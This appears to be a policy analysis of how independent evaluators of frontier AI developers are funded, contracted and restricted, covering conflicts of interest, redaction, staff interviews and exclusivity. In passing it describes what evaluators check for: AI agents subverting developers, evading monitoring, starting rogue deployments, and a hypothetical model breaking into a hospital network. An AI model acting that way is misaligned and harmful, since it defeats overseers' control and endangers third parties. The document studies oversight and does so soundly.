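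The 32% is hard to interpret without knowing how many people gave. A single donor could cause a crisis by withdrawing. Fifty donors would be unlikely to withdraw together, though a damaging report about Anthropic might upset all of them if their wealth depends on the company's value.

The percentages also depend on definitions. Transluce counts a donor as a developer's employee only if the person worked there when making the gift, so a donation from someone who resigned a month earlier and still owns shares would not count as coming from an employee. The percentages exclude free computing credits because the policy defines funding as monetary donations and revenue. Transluce discloses such credits separately, in the research that uses them.

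Accenture's arrangement is simpler, but its conflict of interest is more obvious. In September 2026, Anthropic named the consulting firm its first embedded evaluator, with Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leading the work. Anthropic will fund the work directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, and is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

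Anthropic and Accenture were already business partners. In December 2025, Anthropic announced a joint business group and said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude, its AI model (Anthropic, 2025). A critical report could therefore cost Accenture far more than the evaluation fee. If the fee were $5 million a year and the rest of the partnership brought in $100 million, a 5% fall in that other revenue would cancel out the fee. A large firm can at least survive losing one client, which a small nonprofit may not. But NPR found that the companies' press releases did not address the potential conflict. A group of evaluators has also argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Those evaluators would presumably gain if developers could not hire consulting firms, but that doesn't make their argument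 wrong.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) offers a four-grade scale for comparing these arrangements. The lowest grade is self-review, followed by review by a second team in the same reporting line, and then by a separate organisation that the audited party pays. The highest grade requires someone other than the audited party to appoint and pay the auditor, and the auditor to have enforceable access rights. Accenture is at the third grade. METR does better on payment but does not reach the fourth grade because its access depends on the developer's consent.

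### AEF-1 and the arithmetic of revenue thresholds

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve organisations, has published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. The conditions cover model access, pay that depends on results, and recusal, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026). Transluce follows the standard, and so does SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do in biology.

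Under AEF-1, an evaluator must publish a conflict-of-interest policy and follow it. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) also quotes the standard's rule that the developer under test must not have "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator, and its rules on disclosure. The evaluator must disclose relevant conflicts, including certain shareholdings and whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. The standard forbids control but requires only disclosure of many weaker ties, so an evaluator that earned 40% of its income from one developer could arguably comply if it disclosed this.

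*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends stricter rules, although its many co-authors include staff of METR and Transluce. Lead auditors should not directly own shares in the company they audit, and people who move between developers and audit firms should observe a cooling-off period. Audit firms should keep audits strictly separate from consulting, which could be difficult for Accenture. They should also not depend on any single client for a material share of their revenue.

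In other industries, "material" typically means 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that these thresholds would work for AI, because there are so few frontier developers. An evaluator with contracts of equal value and no other income needs at least seven clients to stay below 15% and ten to stay at 10%. The table assumes that each client pays $1 million a year, roughly the lowest price that Brundage and colleagues estimate for a thorough audit lasting several months.

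| Clients | Share from each client, with no other income | Other income needed to reach 15% | Other income needed to reach 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | $3.7 million | $7 million |
| 5 | 20% | $1.7 million | $5 million |
| 7 | 14% | None | $3 million |
| 10 | 10% | None | None |

Transluce's policy lists seven companies as examples of frontier developers. An evaluator with equal contracts from all seven would barely pass the 15% test. If one company paid twice as much as each of the others, it would supply 25% of the evaluator's fees, and the evaluator would fail. If two evaluators divided the seven developers between them, both would fail. A strict threshold could therefore push the market towards one evaluator that works for every developer, whereas Brundage and colleagues want a large and diverse pool of evaluators.

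They suggest that AI may need a higher threshold, or that audit firms could take on other work. Other work lowers the percentage, but an evaluator that earns half its income from testing hospital software could still rely on one developer for access to the models it most wants to study.

A threshold also measures whether losing a client would endanger the firm, not whether the client can reward it. Accenture is so large that Anthropic's fees would probably fall well below the threshold, despite their joint business group. Transluce had no paying clients, so a test based on fees would not count the 32% of its revenue that came from one developer's employees.

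### The dispute over AEF-1

Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 misses conflicts that other fields routinely catch. Its employment question covers only staff who "simultaneously" work for the developer, so an evaluator who left the company last month, or has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. The scientific journal *PNAS* treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Bak-Coleman cites an assessment of Anthropic in which one evaluator was discussing a job with the company, yet the checklist correctly recorded no simultaneous employment.

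He also objects that the standard does not expressly stop a developer's competitor from controlling the evaluator. In November 2026, OpenAI named Goodfire as an embedded assessor. Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not forbid the arrangement on that basis alone. The public announcements do not show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, but the investment is a rare case of a developer buying a share in an evaluator.

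Other objections are that donors' stakes in AI companies can go undisclosed and that AEF-1 can't stop the hope of future access from affecting a current evaluation. An earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), described a wider pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move among all three. Governance overlaps too, since a METR board member was a founding adviser at Transluce. Bak-Coleman applies a test from METR's own policy: whether full details of a conflict would make a reasonable outsider trust an assessment materially less. He does not claim that these ties altered any particular finding.

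The best reply came about two months before his posts, when Robin Bloomfield told NPR that evaluators need expertise, and that experts' careers will probably have crossed with those of the people they assess. Bloomfield is a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard and has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluations for the British government. Brundage and colleagues similarly warn that excluding everyone with shares in an AI company could leave too few qualified auditors. If a long cooling-off period is impractical, they suggest that recent employees could do narrow technical tasks as subcontractors without leading the audit.

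This is a good reason to let former employees work on evaluations, but not to leave their former jobs off the checklist. An evaluator can disclose that someone left OpenAI six months ago without losing that person's expertise. Evaluators could answer that AEF-1's general duty to disclose relevant conflicts already covers job talks, even if no checklist question mentions them. Bak-Coleman's example partly supports this, because he learned of the job talks from a disclosure on METR's own website. But a less careful evaluator could complete the checklist and stop there, so he is right that specific questions would help.

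The reply is weaker on funding and future access. Expertise may explain why an evaluator hires people from developers, but not why it should take donations from developers' employees. Disclosure doesn't solve the problem of access, because an evaluator that tells readers it hopes to test a developer's next model still has that hope.

### What laws and public pledges add

Two California laws from September 2026 regulate evaluators without requiring anyone to hire them. SB 813 lets the state's Government Operations Agency designate "independent verification organizations" that can show expertise, independence and documented methods. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. According to Kalkar and colleagues, SB 813 does not require developers to obtain an evaluation. A developer that wants one presumably still chooses and pays the evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues mention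 no duty under either law to send the resulting report to the state.

Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, requires outside audits starting in 2028. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes the clause requiring large frontier developers to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit". The developer therefore appoints the auditor. "Retain" suggests that the developer also pays the auditor, although the clause doesn't specify who pays or who receives the report. The audit covers compliance with the law's requirements, such as publishing a safety framework, which is a narrower question than whether the developer's models are safe.

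According to Kalkar and colleagues, auditors under the Illinois law must also be "financially independent" of frontier companies. If this only bars auditors from owning shares in a developer or doing other business with it, the developer can still pay them an ordinary fee. If it bars them from relying heavily on one developer's fees, the shortage of clients will be a problem for the state. If it bars any payment from a developer, someone else will have to pay, and the quoted clause does not provide for that.

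In the White House Accord of September 2026, a voluntary pledge, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on assessing their safety practices. As NPR describes it, the companies would take these steps themselves, so they appear free to choose the evaluator. NPR does not mention who would pay the evaluator or receive its reports. A company could apparently keep its promise by paying an evaluator it chose to report only to its management.

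Under Connecticut's pilot programme, the state can select up to five organisations to assess AI systems against standards it sets, and companies that pass can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. This gives companies a reason to volunteer, but it also gives them a stronger interest in a favourable result, so the evaluators' independence matters more.

### Weakening one payer's hold

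Kalkar and colleagues propose that developers should no longer choose their evaluators or pay them directly. The law would require developers to pay fees into a common fund, on a sliding scale. A fund administrator that neither developers nor evaluators help to govern would choose and pay the evaluators. Evaluators would bid by submitting test plans, and a committee would compare costs only among the technically adequate plans. A developer could object to an evaluator by documenting a conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications.

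The evaluator would be paid at agreed milestones whatever it found. A separate reserve would pay for repeat tests, which neither the developers nor the original evaluator could veto. The plan resembles the Gujarat reform, which also assigned auditors, paid them centrally and had their work checked independently.

The precedents Kalkar and colleagues cite support parts of this plan better than the whole. American public companies must pay fees to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which shows that a law can make an industry fund oversight. But that board oversees auditors, and the companies still hire the auditors. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority is a closer precedent for assigning evaluators because it can appoint an expert reviewer and make the regulated firm pay.

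Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. If seven developers each needed two $1 million audits a year, the fund would need $14 million a year plus its own running costs. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, an average of at least $200 million a year each. Making the fund compulsory is harder, but it matters because a developer could leave a voluntary pool whose evaluators it disliked.

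A compulsory fund would also become the evaluators' main payer. An evaluator that did only assigned work would get all its fees from the fund, so the revenue threshold would make sense only if it traced those fees to the developers who pay into it. The administrator probably wants accurate reports more than a developer does, but it could still favour evaluators who cause no trouble. Kalkar and colleagues try to limit this with published rules, fixed terms for committee members and independent audits of the fund.

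Milestone payments reward an evaluator for faithfully following its approved plan and documenting any changes, so the evaluator gains little by searching harder for dangers the plan missed. Kalkar and colleagues would use quality reviews to decide who gets future work, but a reviewer may also miss a danger that nobody thought to look for.

Assigning evaluators would weaken the pressure to please developers, because a developer with no influence over next year's assignment could not reward a discreet evaluator with another contract. Developers could still offer jobs, free computing or better access, so the fund's rules would have to ban such favours or require their disclosure. Assignment also needs several qualified candidates. Andrew Freedman, who heads a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification, told NPR that the field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide. Some specialised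 tests may have only one or two qualified evaluators.

Multi-year grants do not change who pays, but they make each renewal less urgent. An evaluator on a one-year grant publishes every report shortly before a funding decision, while an evaluator on a six-year grant publishes its first reports years before one. Meta used a similar arrangement for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. It put an initial $130 million for six years into a trust and cannot take the money back. Trustees must also agree before anyone ends a board member's contract. The trust delays Meta's influence but does not remove it, because the board still relies on Meta to add money.

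Long grants also protect evaluators that do poor work, so they need some outside check on quality. Staggering the grants would help with the renewal problem. If four funders each gave a quarter of an evaluator's budget for four years, and one grant ended each year, no single renewal decision could remove more than 25% of its income. Staggered grants would not secure access to models, however. Leading developers release a new model about every two months on average, by Kalkar and colleagues' figures, and an evaluator without a legal right of access may have to request it again each time.

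## What evaluators' contracts allow them to see and publish

A developer that gives an evaluator access also decides what the evaluator may see and how much of it may be made public. In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI described their terms for embedded evaluators. Both companies left the evaluators fairly free to reach their own conclusions, but kept much more control over what supporting evidence readers could see.

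Most of what outsiders know about these terms comes from announcements and press reports, not the signed contracts. Announcements can omit awkward clauses, so a contract may contain terms that nobody has reported.

### The negotiations and the open letter

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed within days that they should have "editorial independence". But Reuters, citing two people familiar with the private talks, reported that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, Anthropic had apparently softened its position towards some evaluators.

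Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it would keep the right to comment on and approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said that it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions. Anthropic's reply confirms much of the story, since a right to approve a report is editorial control by most definitions.

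The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September, calls for evaluators to have full editorial control and the same access as a company's highly privileged employees. Under its terms, companies could require redactions only within a time limit and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. The letter also calls for several evaluation organisations at each company, direct contact with the company's board, and protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding. More than 200 researchers had signed it by mid-October, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton.

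Everyone signed in a personal capacity, but some signatories worked at METR, Transluce and SecureBio, so they were partly asking for better terms for their own employers. The letter probably still helped them, because a company that had just promised editorial independence would have found it embarrassing to be caught refusing it. This is a guess, since Reuters does not report why Anthropic acted.

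### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun to give METR employee-like access and was sorting evaluators into three tiers. Reuters describes what each tier allows. First-tier evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluators may challenge in public. Third-tier evaluators have similar publication rights and also get access much like an employee's.

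METR was the only evaluator in the third tier. Six of its staff received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Their access excluded customer data, legally privileged material such as advice from lawyers, and model architecture (the design of the AI models). According to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, an article on the French technology site Clubic, Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks.

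SecureBio was in the first tier. It had published a pilot review of one Anthropic risk report and was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the next. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish afterwards. Faculty's tier was not reported, but Anthropic said its partnerships other than the one with METR were at an early stage and had more limited rights.

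Clubic reports that newer evaluators start with less access so that Anthropic can see whether they keep secrets and have the necessary skills. Agency theory recommends this kind of trial assignment, and it seems reasonable for a company handing over sensitive information. But Anthropic is also the company under review. SecureBio has to write about Anthropic's weapons safeguards while Anthropic decides whether to give it more access. If Anthropic did, outsiders would struggle to tell whether SecureBio had earned that access by keeping secrets or by going easy on Anthropic.

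### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, is to place six people inside OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt.

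METR's agreement starts from a training run rather than a list of claims. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, in which a model learns from rewards for what it does. METR sets its own priorities within that run and the agreed access. It can take samples of checkpoints (versions of the model saved during training) and of the records that OpenAI's monitoring systems produced. METR and OpenAI had also provisionally agreed on a second assessment of those monitoring systems.

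ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Transluce will examine OpenAI's own alignment evaluations to see what they miss. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training. OpenAI says its own researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's work, though Goodfire will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz reasonably thinks this looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. Goodfire may well make the models safer, but mainly helping a developer fix problems is a different job from telling everyone else whether those problems exist.

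Evaluators' control over their methods predates all of these agreements. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* had already described independent lab work as open-ended testing in which outside teams apply their own methods. The new agreements mainly add access to internal material. The table compares the two most fully reported arrangements with the letter.

| Term | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo | Open letter |
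|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four claims about subversion, over four months | AI systems, serious incidents and company practices |
| Access | Close to that of internal risk teams, without customer data, privileged material or architecture | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems | Equal to that of highly privileged employees, except for customers' and third parties' data |
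| Staff interviews | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Pre-approved staff; OpenAI must know before others talk | Candid one-to-one conversations |
| Publication | No veto for Anthropic | Two reports, with limits on using what staff say | Full editorial control |
| Redaction | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable | Time-limited and only for listed purposes |
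| Disputes | METR can question redactions publicly | Apollo can explain the effect of redactions and report refused statements | Direct contact with the board |
| Exclusivity | No ban reported; a separate team inside METR | No ban reported | Not addressed, but each company should have several evaluators |

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". The November terms fall short of this. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with choosing credible evaluators when nobody forced it to, but argues that it has not kept Altman's promise. OpenAI presents the agreements as part of what it promised under the White House Accord, a much vaguer commitment that is easier to meet.

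### Interviews with pre-approved staff

Apollo can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told the reporters that only two of the four evaluators seemed to have real permission to talk to employees. She also objected that none of them could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

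OpenAI answered that evaluators can ask to meet people who are not on the list, and that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet. It expects the relationships to deepen over time. A list also has some practical use, because it directs the evaluator to people who know the relevant system and lets the company brief those people on what they must keep secret.

Even a list drawn up in good faith can leave out the employees who noticed a problem. Suppose 20 employees worked on a training run, three of them noticed something worrying, and OpenAI approves eight. A random choice would leave out all three about 19% of the time. A manager would not choose at random, and one who approved the most senior people, or those still on the project, might miss a junior engineer who complained and moved to another team. A manager who knew which three had noticed the problem could leave them all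 out.

An evaluator that could approach all 20 might also have time for only eight interviews, but it could use the earlier ones to choose the later ones. Apollo can do this only by asking OpenAI for another name, which reveals to OpenAI where the investigation is heading.

Under the rule on unapproved employees, an engineer who wants to report a problem quietly must accept that the company will hear about the contact first. OpenAI had recently dismissed three employees who worked on safety, who later said they feared the company was retreating from embedded evaluation. Whatever the reasons for the dismissals, they would probably not encourage a nervous engineer to come forward.

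The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, which would be closer to the letter's terms. Reuters reported that one measure under discussion would instead have company employees watch embedded teams as they work. This could stop an evaluator from copying a secret, but few people would criticise their manager with an observer present.

### A remark that the company will not confirm

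Under an unusual rule in its agreement, Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless it can establish the information independently or OpenAI vouches for it in a formal attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer on the approved list tells Apollo that the team switched off a monitor for a weekend because it was slowing the work down. This is directly relevant to the claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, since the monitor could have caught an attempt. Apollo asks OpenAI to attest to the remark, and OpenAI declines.

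Apollo cannot now publish what the engineer said, but it can look for other evidence. Its access includes monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged, so it might find that the records stop on Friday evening and resume on Monday morning. It could then report the gap, because it can prove the gap from the records alone, but not the reason for it, which it knows only from the conversation. OpenAI might ask Apollo to redact the name of the monitor as confidential, but could not require a redaction just because the gap looked bad.

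If Apollo cannot see the records for that weekend, it has less to publish. It can report that OpenAI declined an attestation and that Apollo therefore cannot confirm that monitoring covered the whole period. The terms Apollo has described do not specify how much detail it may give. Reporting a refused attestation "concerning a gap in monitoring" would give most of the secret away, but reporting one "on one matter" would tell readers almost nothing.

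It is also unclear whether the remark may affect Apollo's verdict. If Apollo considered the claim well supported before the conversation and only weakly supported after it, OpenAI could argue that the lower rating is itself information based on an employee discussion. Apollo has the better argument, because a right to explain how a refusal limits its conclusions would mean little if the conclusions had to ignore the remark. But Apollo would have to persuade OpenAI of this before publication.

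There are good reasons for such a rule. Engineers can be wrong, particularly about systems they did not build, and a company may fairly object to a report that presents office gossip as a finding. A refusal also need not mean the company is hiding something. California sued OpenAI over loss of control of its models in the same week that the company announced these agreements, and OpenAI's lawyers might hesitate over any formal statement, even a true one, that could end up in court.

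For the same reasons, a refusal is weak evidence about whether the remark was true. Suppose half of the remarks Apollo asks about are true, and OpenAI attests to a quarter of the true ones and none of the false ones. A refused remark is then true 43% of the time, only slightly below the 50% before Apollo asked. If OpenAI attested to 90% of the true remarks, that figure would be 9%. A single refusal therefore puts little pressure on the company, but a report listing eight refusals out of ten requests would make it look bad.

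Nobody has reported an attestation rule in Anthropic's agreement with METR, so METR could presumably publish the same remark unless it fell into a category that Anthropic can redact.

### Conclusions without the evidence

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) justifies restricting evaluators on the grounds that some information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. It describes evaluators as a way around the problem, because they see what the public cannot and then share evidence and "reasoned conclusions" about the risks. Customer data is a simpler case, because it belongs to people who never agreed to an inspection. The open letter also accepts an exception for it.

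Confidentiality is harder to handle when the confidential information is also the evidence for the evaluator's findings. One example is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research. This work began before the embedding programme and had different terms. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

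Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that an account of what was driving the speedup would be commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

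The companies' critics should not dismiss this argument as an excuse. If the evidence amounts to a recipe, publishing it to prove that the recipe works would be reckless. But the argument also suits the company, and outsiders cannot tell when it is true, because a redacted detail that would help a rival looks the same as one that would merely embarrass Anthropic.

Critics mainly complain that the developer picks the evidence at every stage. It decides which models and documents the evaluator sees and, at OpenAI, which employees it meets. It then decides which of the facts the evaluator has learned are too sensitive to publish. This selection could steer an evaluator's conclusions even if the evaluator has full control over them. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI who now heads the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access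 "comes at a cost", even if nobody says so.

The terms vary a good deal even for a single evaluator. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR wrote a private report for each participating developer. Each developer approved the non-public information that METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, conducted a pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring system under tighter terms. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions.

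That last term is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement to Reuters that its evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. The statement may describe OpenAI's usual practice, or what it had adopted by October. Apollo's terms are better than the pilot's on this point, since Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. METR and Redwood had said they expected more transparency in future work.

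Anthropic's embedding terms should improve on those for the November report, because they replace "any non-public information" with narrow categories fixed in advance. How much they improve depends on the categories. If one covers training methods, Anthropic could remove much the same evidence again, and METR could only complain about it. METR told Reuters, in *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, that its report would openly describe the limits on its work.

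A developer can protect some secrets without changing the report. In the OpenAI pilot, staff accompanied the two visiting researchers on site, and the researchers used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. These precautions make a leak less likely, but they don't help when the evaluator wants to publish a secret as evidence. In that case, a second evaluator could read the unredacted report under the same duty of secrecy and say publicly whether it agreed. Meeting the letter's demand for several evaluators at each company, with freedom to explain how their conclusions differ, would allow something like this, but none of the reported terms provides for it.

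### Review periods and cooling-off periods

A developer can also weaken a report by delaying it. A disclosure period is the time between when an evaluator hands over its findings and when it may publish them. The developer can use that time to check the findings for secrets and fix any weakness the evaluator found. The OpenAI pilot ended on 11 August, and its public summary appeared about ten weeks later, on 22 October. By then, OpenAI said, it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

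Some delay is sensible because it gives a company time to close a way around its safeguards before evaluators publish it. But developers release new models so often that a newer model could easily replace the one a report describes during a ten-week wait. The letter calls for a time limit on redaction, and METR called for timely publication in its October proposal. The reported terms of the new agreements don't specify a number of days. Without a fixed limit, a developer could keep asking for another week and never formally refuse publication.

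A cooling-off period is a contractually required wait before someone can take certain new work. It can stop a developer's former employee from evaluating that developer too soon, which protects readers from an overly favorable report. It can also stop an evaluator from moving to a rival developer too soon, which protects the secrets of the developer they evaluated. The reported terms of the October and November agreements include neither rule.

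The rule that protects secrets could keep specialists away from other developers for a long time. Apollo's six people will spend a total of 24 person-months inside OpenAI. If each then had to wait six months before an embedded assignment at a rival, the waits would total 36 person-months. They could do other work in that time, but specialists in deceptive AI behaviour are scarce and the rivals need them too. A developer that had to pay for the wait would probably ask for a shorter one.

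### A ban on working for two developers at once

Exclusivity came up in the autumn talks because both companies worried that embedded staff might carry proprietary information to competitors. Reuters reported that one measure under discussion, but not agreed, would stop evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. The proposal is ambiguous because "evaluators" could mean individual people or whole organisations, and a ban on organisations would be much broader.

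A ban that applied to individuals would be fairly mild. METR would need separate teams for Anthropic and OpenAI, which it would probably want anyway. The main problem would be rare skills. If only one person at METR could run a certain test, one of the two companies would have to do without it.

A ban on organisations would be much harsher. Anthropic had named three evaluators and OpenAI four, but METR was on both lists, so there were six organisations in total. Under such a ban, one of the developers would lose METR. If Anthropic kept it, Anthropic would gain some protection for its secrets, but OpenAI would need another evaluator. The public would lose a body that could examine both companies and say which had the better safeguards, and METR's donors would get an evaluator that covered only one of the two.

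METR would also become more dependent on Anthropic, with no second developer to fall back on. In the earlier models of exclusive dealing, the developer has to outbid its rival for exclusivity. METR takes no money from developers, so it would not be paid for accepting this dependence.

Anthropic seems to have accepted weaker protections. Clubic reports that even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded METR team's work. Anthropic also withholds model architecture from its evaluators because they may work for other companies. OpenAI signed METR a month later, so no ban between these three can have covered whole organisations, although one might have covered individuals.

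The wall between teams can also block useful information. If METR's Anthropic team discovers a new way for a model to evade monitoring, both METR's OpenAI team and OpenAI itself would benefit from knowing about it. Contracts rarely make clear whether the first team may share the general lesson without the details. The letter's signatories want evaluators to explain publicly where their conclusions differ, which is hard to do if their contracts prevent them from comparing findings.

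Buying an evaluator would be a more complete form of exclusivity. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. As the owner, OpenAI could have decided whom Goodfire worked for without negotiating an exclusivity clause.

### Gaps in the contracts

All of these agreements leave some decisions open. Residual control rights, the rights to make those decisions, matter most when the two sides disagree. The table shows who appears to hold them under the reported terms.

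| Open question | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Does a passage qualify for redaction? | Anthropic, though METR can object in public | Probably OpenAI, though Apollo can explain the effect |
| Can the evaluator see something that the company withheld? | Anthropic, after an internal review | OpenAI |
| Can it interview someone new? | No approval rule reported | OpenAI, at Apollo's request |
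| Does access continue? | Probably Anthropic | Probably OpenAI, after four months |
| Whom can it warn about a danger outside the agreed scope? | Not reported | Not reported |

Neither agreement is known to provide for an arbitrator in disputes over redaction. METR can object publicly to a redaction, but it must still leave the passage out. A public objection puts some pressure on a company that cares about its reputation, but much less on one that has already decided secrecy is worth the criticism.

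OpenAI can also restrict Apollo's access to particular information for security or technical reasons or to protect intellectual property, according to The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*, a Russian news report. Technical reasons could include both a database that is difficult to copy and one that OpenAI would rather not open. As a safeguard, Apollo's reports will include the questions it could not assess.

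The other agreements have wider gaps. SecureBio's promotion depends on Anthropic's judgement. Goodfire will publish findings "as the collaboration progresses", with no set date or minimum. METR chooses its priorities at OpenAI, but only within a single training run, so it would need OpenAI's agreement to follow a problem into another run. OpenAI argued in September that developers and evaluators should agree on scope and access before testing begins. That prevents some disputes, but it also sets the limits before the evaluator knows where the problems are.

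Outside rules do little to fill these gaps. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice. They propose a common way to describe levels of access, which would at least let a regulator compare one contract with another. Until somebody adopts such a scheme, the developer makes the first judgment about what access is appropriate.

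The biggest gap in the reported terms concerns warnings. Suppose Apollo's team, while checking for subversion, learns that a model has found a way into a hospital's computer network. This finding would be outside Apollo's four claims and probably confidential. The letter's signatories would let Apollo go straight to OpenAI's board. The reported terms don't give Apollo a right to do that or to call the hospital, so it would have to ask OpenAI first or risk breaching its contract.

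## Case records of evaluators that serve several AI companies

METR and Irregular, a commercial firm that tests what AI models can do in cybersecurity, were each working for several rival developers at once well before the embedding agreements of autumn 2026. Each developer dealt with the evaluator separately, so these evaluators' records are the closest thing available to a case study of common agency in AI evaluation.

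### Four private reports and a public one

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed whether the AI agents that developers use internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without humans' knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal model, including its unedited reasoning, and told METR in confidence how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that agents at these companies could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust. Neal & Leroy, the law firm that advised METR on the agreements, says the public report runs to more than 300 pages.

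METR gave each company a private report about it, and the company could then keep its own non-public facts out of the public report. No company had the right to approve the public report. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments. Some of METR's earlier agreements had required it to submit reports for approval, so this arrangement gave it more independence.

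A company could also withdraw for any reason until it approved the use of its information, and METR would not announce that it had left. All four named companies stayed. There is no evidence that a fifth started and withdrew, but an unannounced withdrawal might leave none. If five companies had each had an independent 20% chance of receiving a private report embarrassing enough to make them leave, all five would have stayed only 33% of the time, and the public report would have tended to cover the companies with less to hide.

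METR says that its work depends on strong relationships with developers, and that this affected both the design of the pilot and smaller decisions. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its main conclusions.

Any careful evaluator would leave out claims it cannot defend, but METR doesn't say whether it held flattering claims to the same standard as unflattering ones, which matters more. Suppose a draft contained ten weak claims that flattered a company and ten that did not, and METR dropped six of the unflattering ones and none of the flattering ones. The remaining claims would be no less accurate than before, but the report would make the company look better.

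Redactions could have a similar effect. METR noted a redaction only if it judged the material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and companies removed some interesting supporting details without any note. If METR had found ten examples of a problem and a company removed eight, the other two might still support the conclusion. Readers would then see much less evidence than METR had seen, without being told that any was missing.

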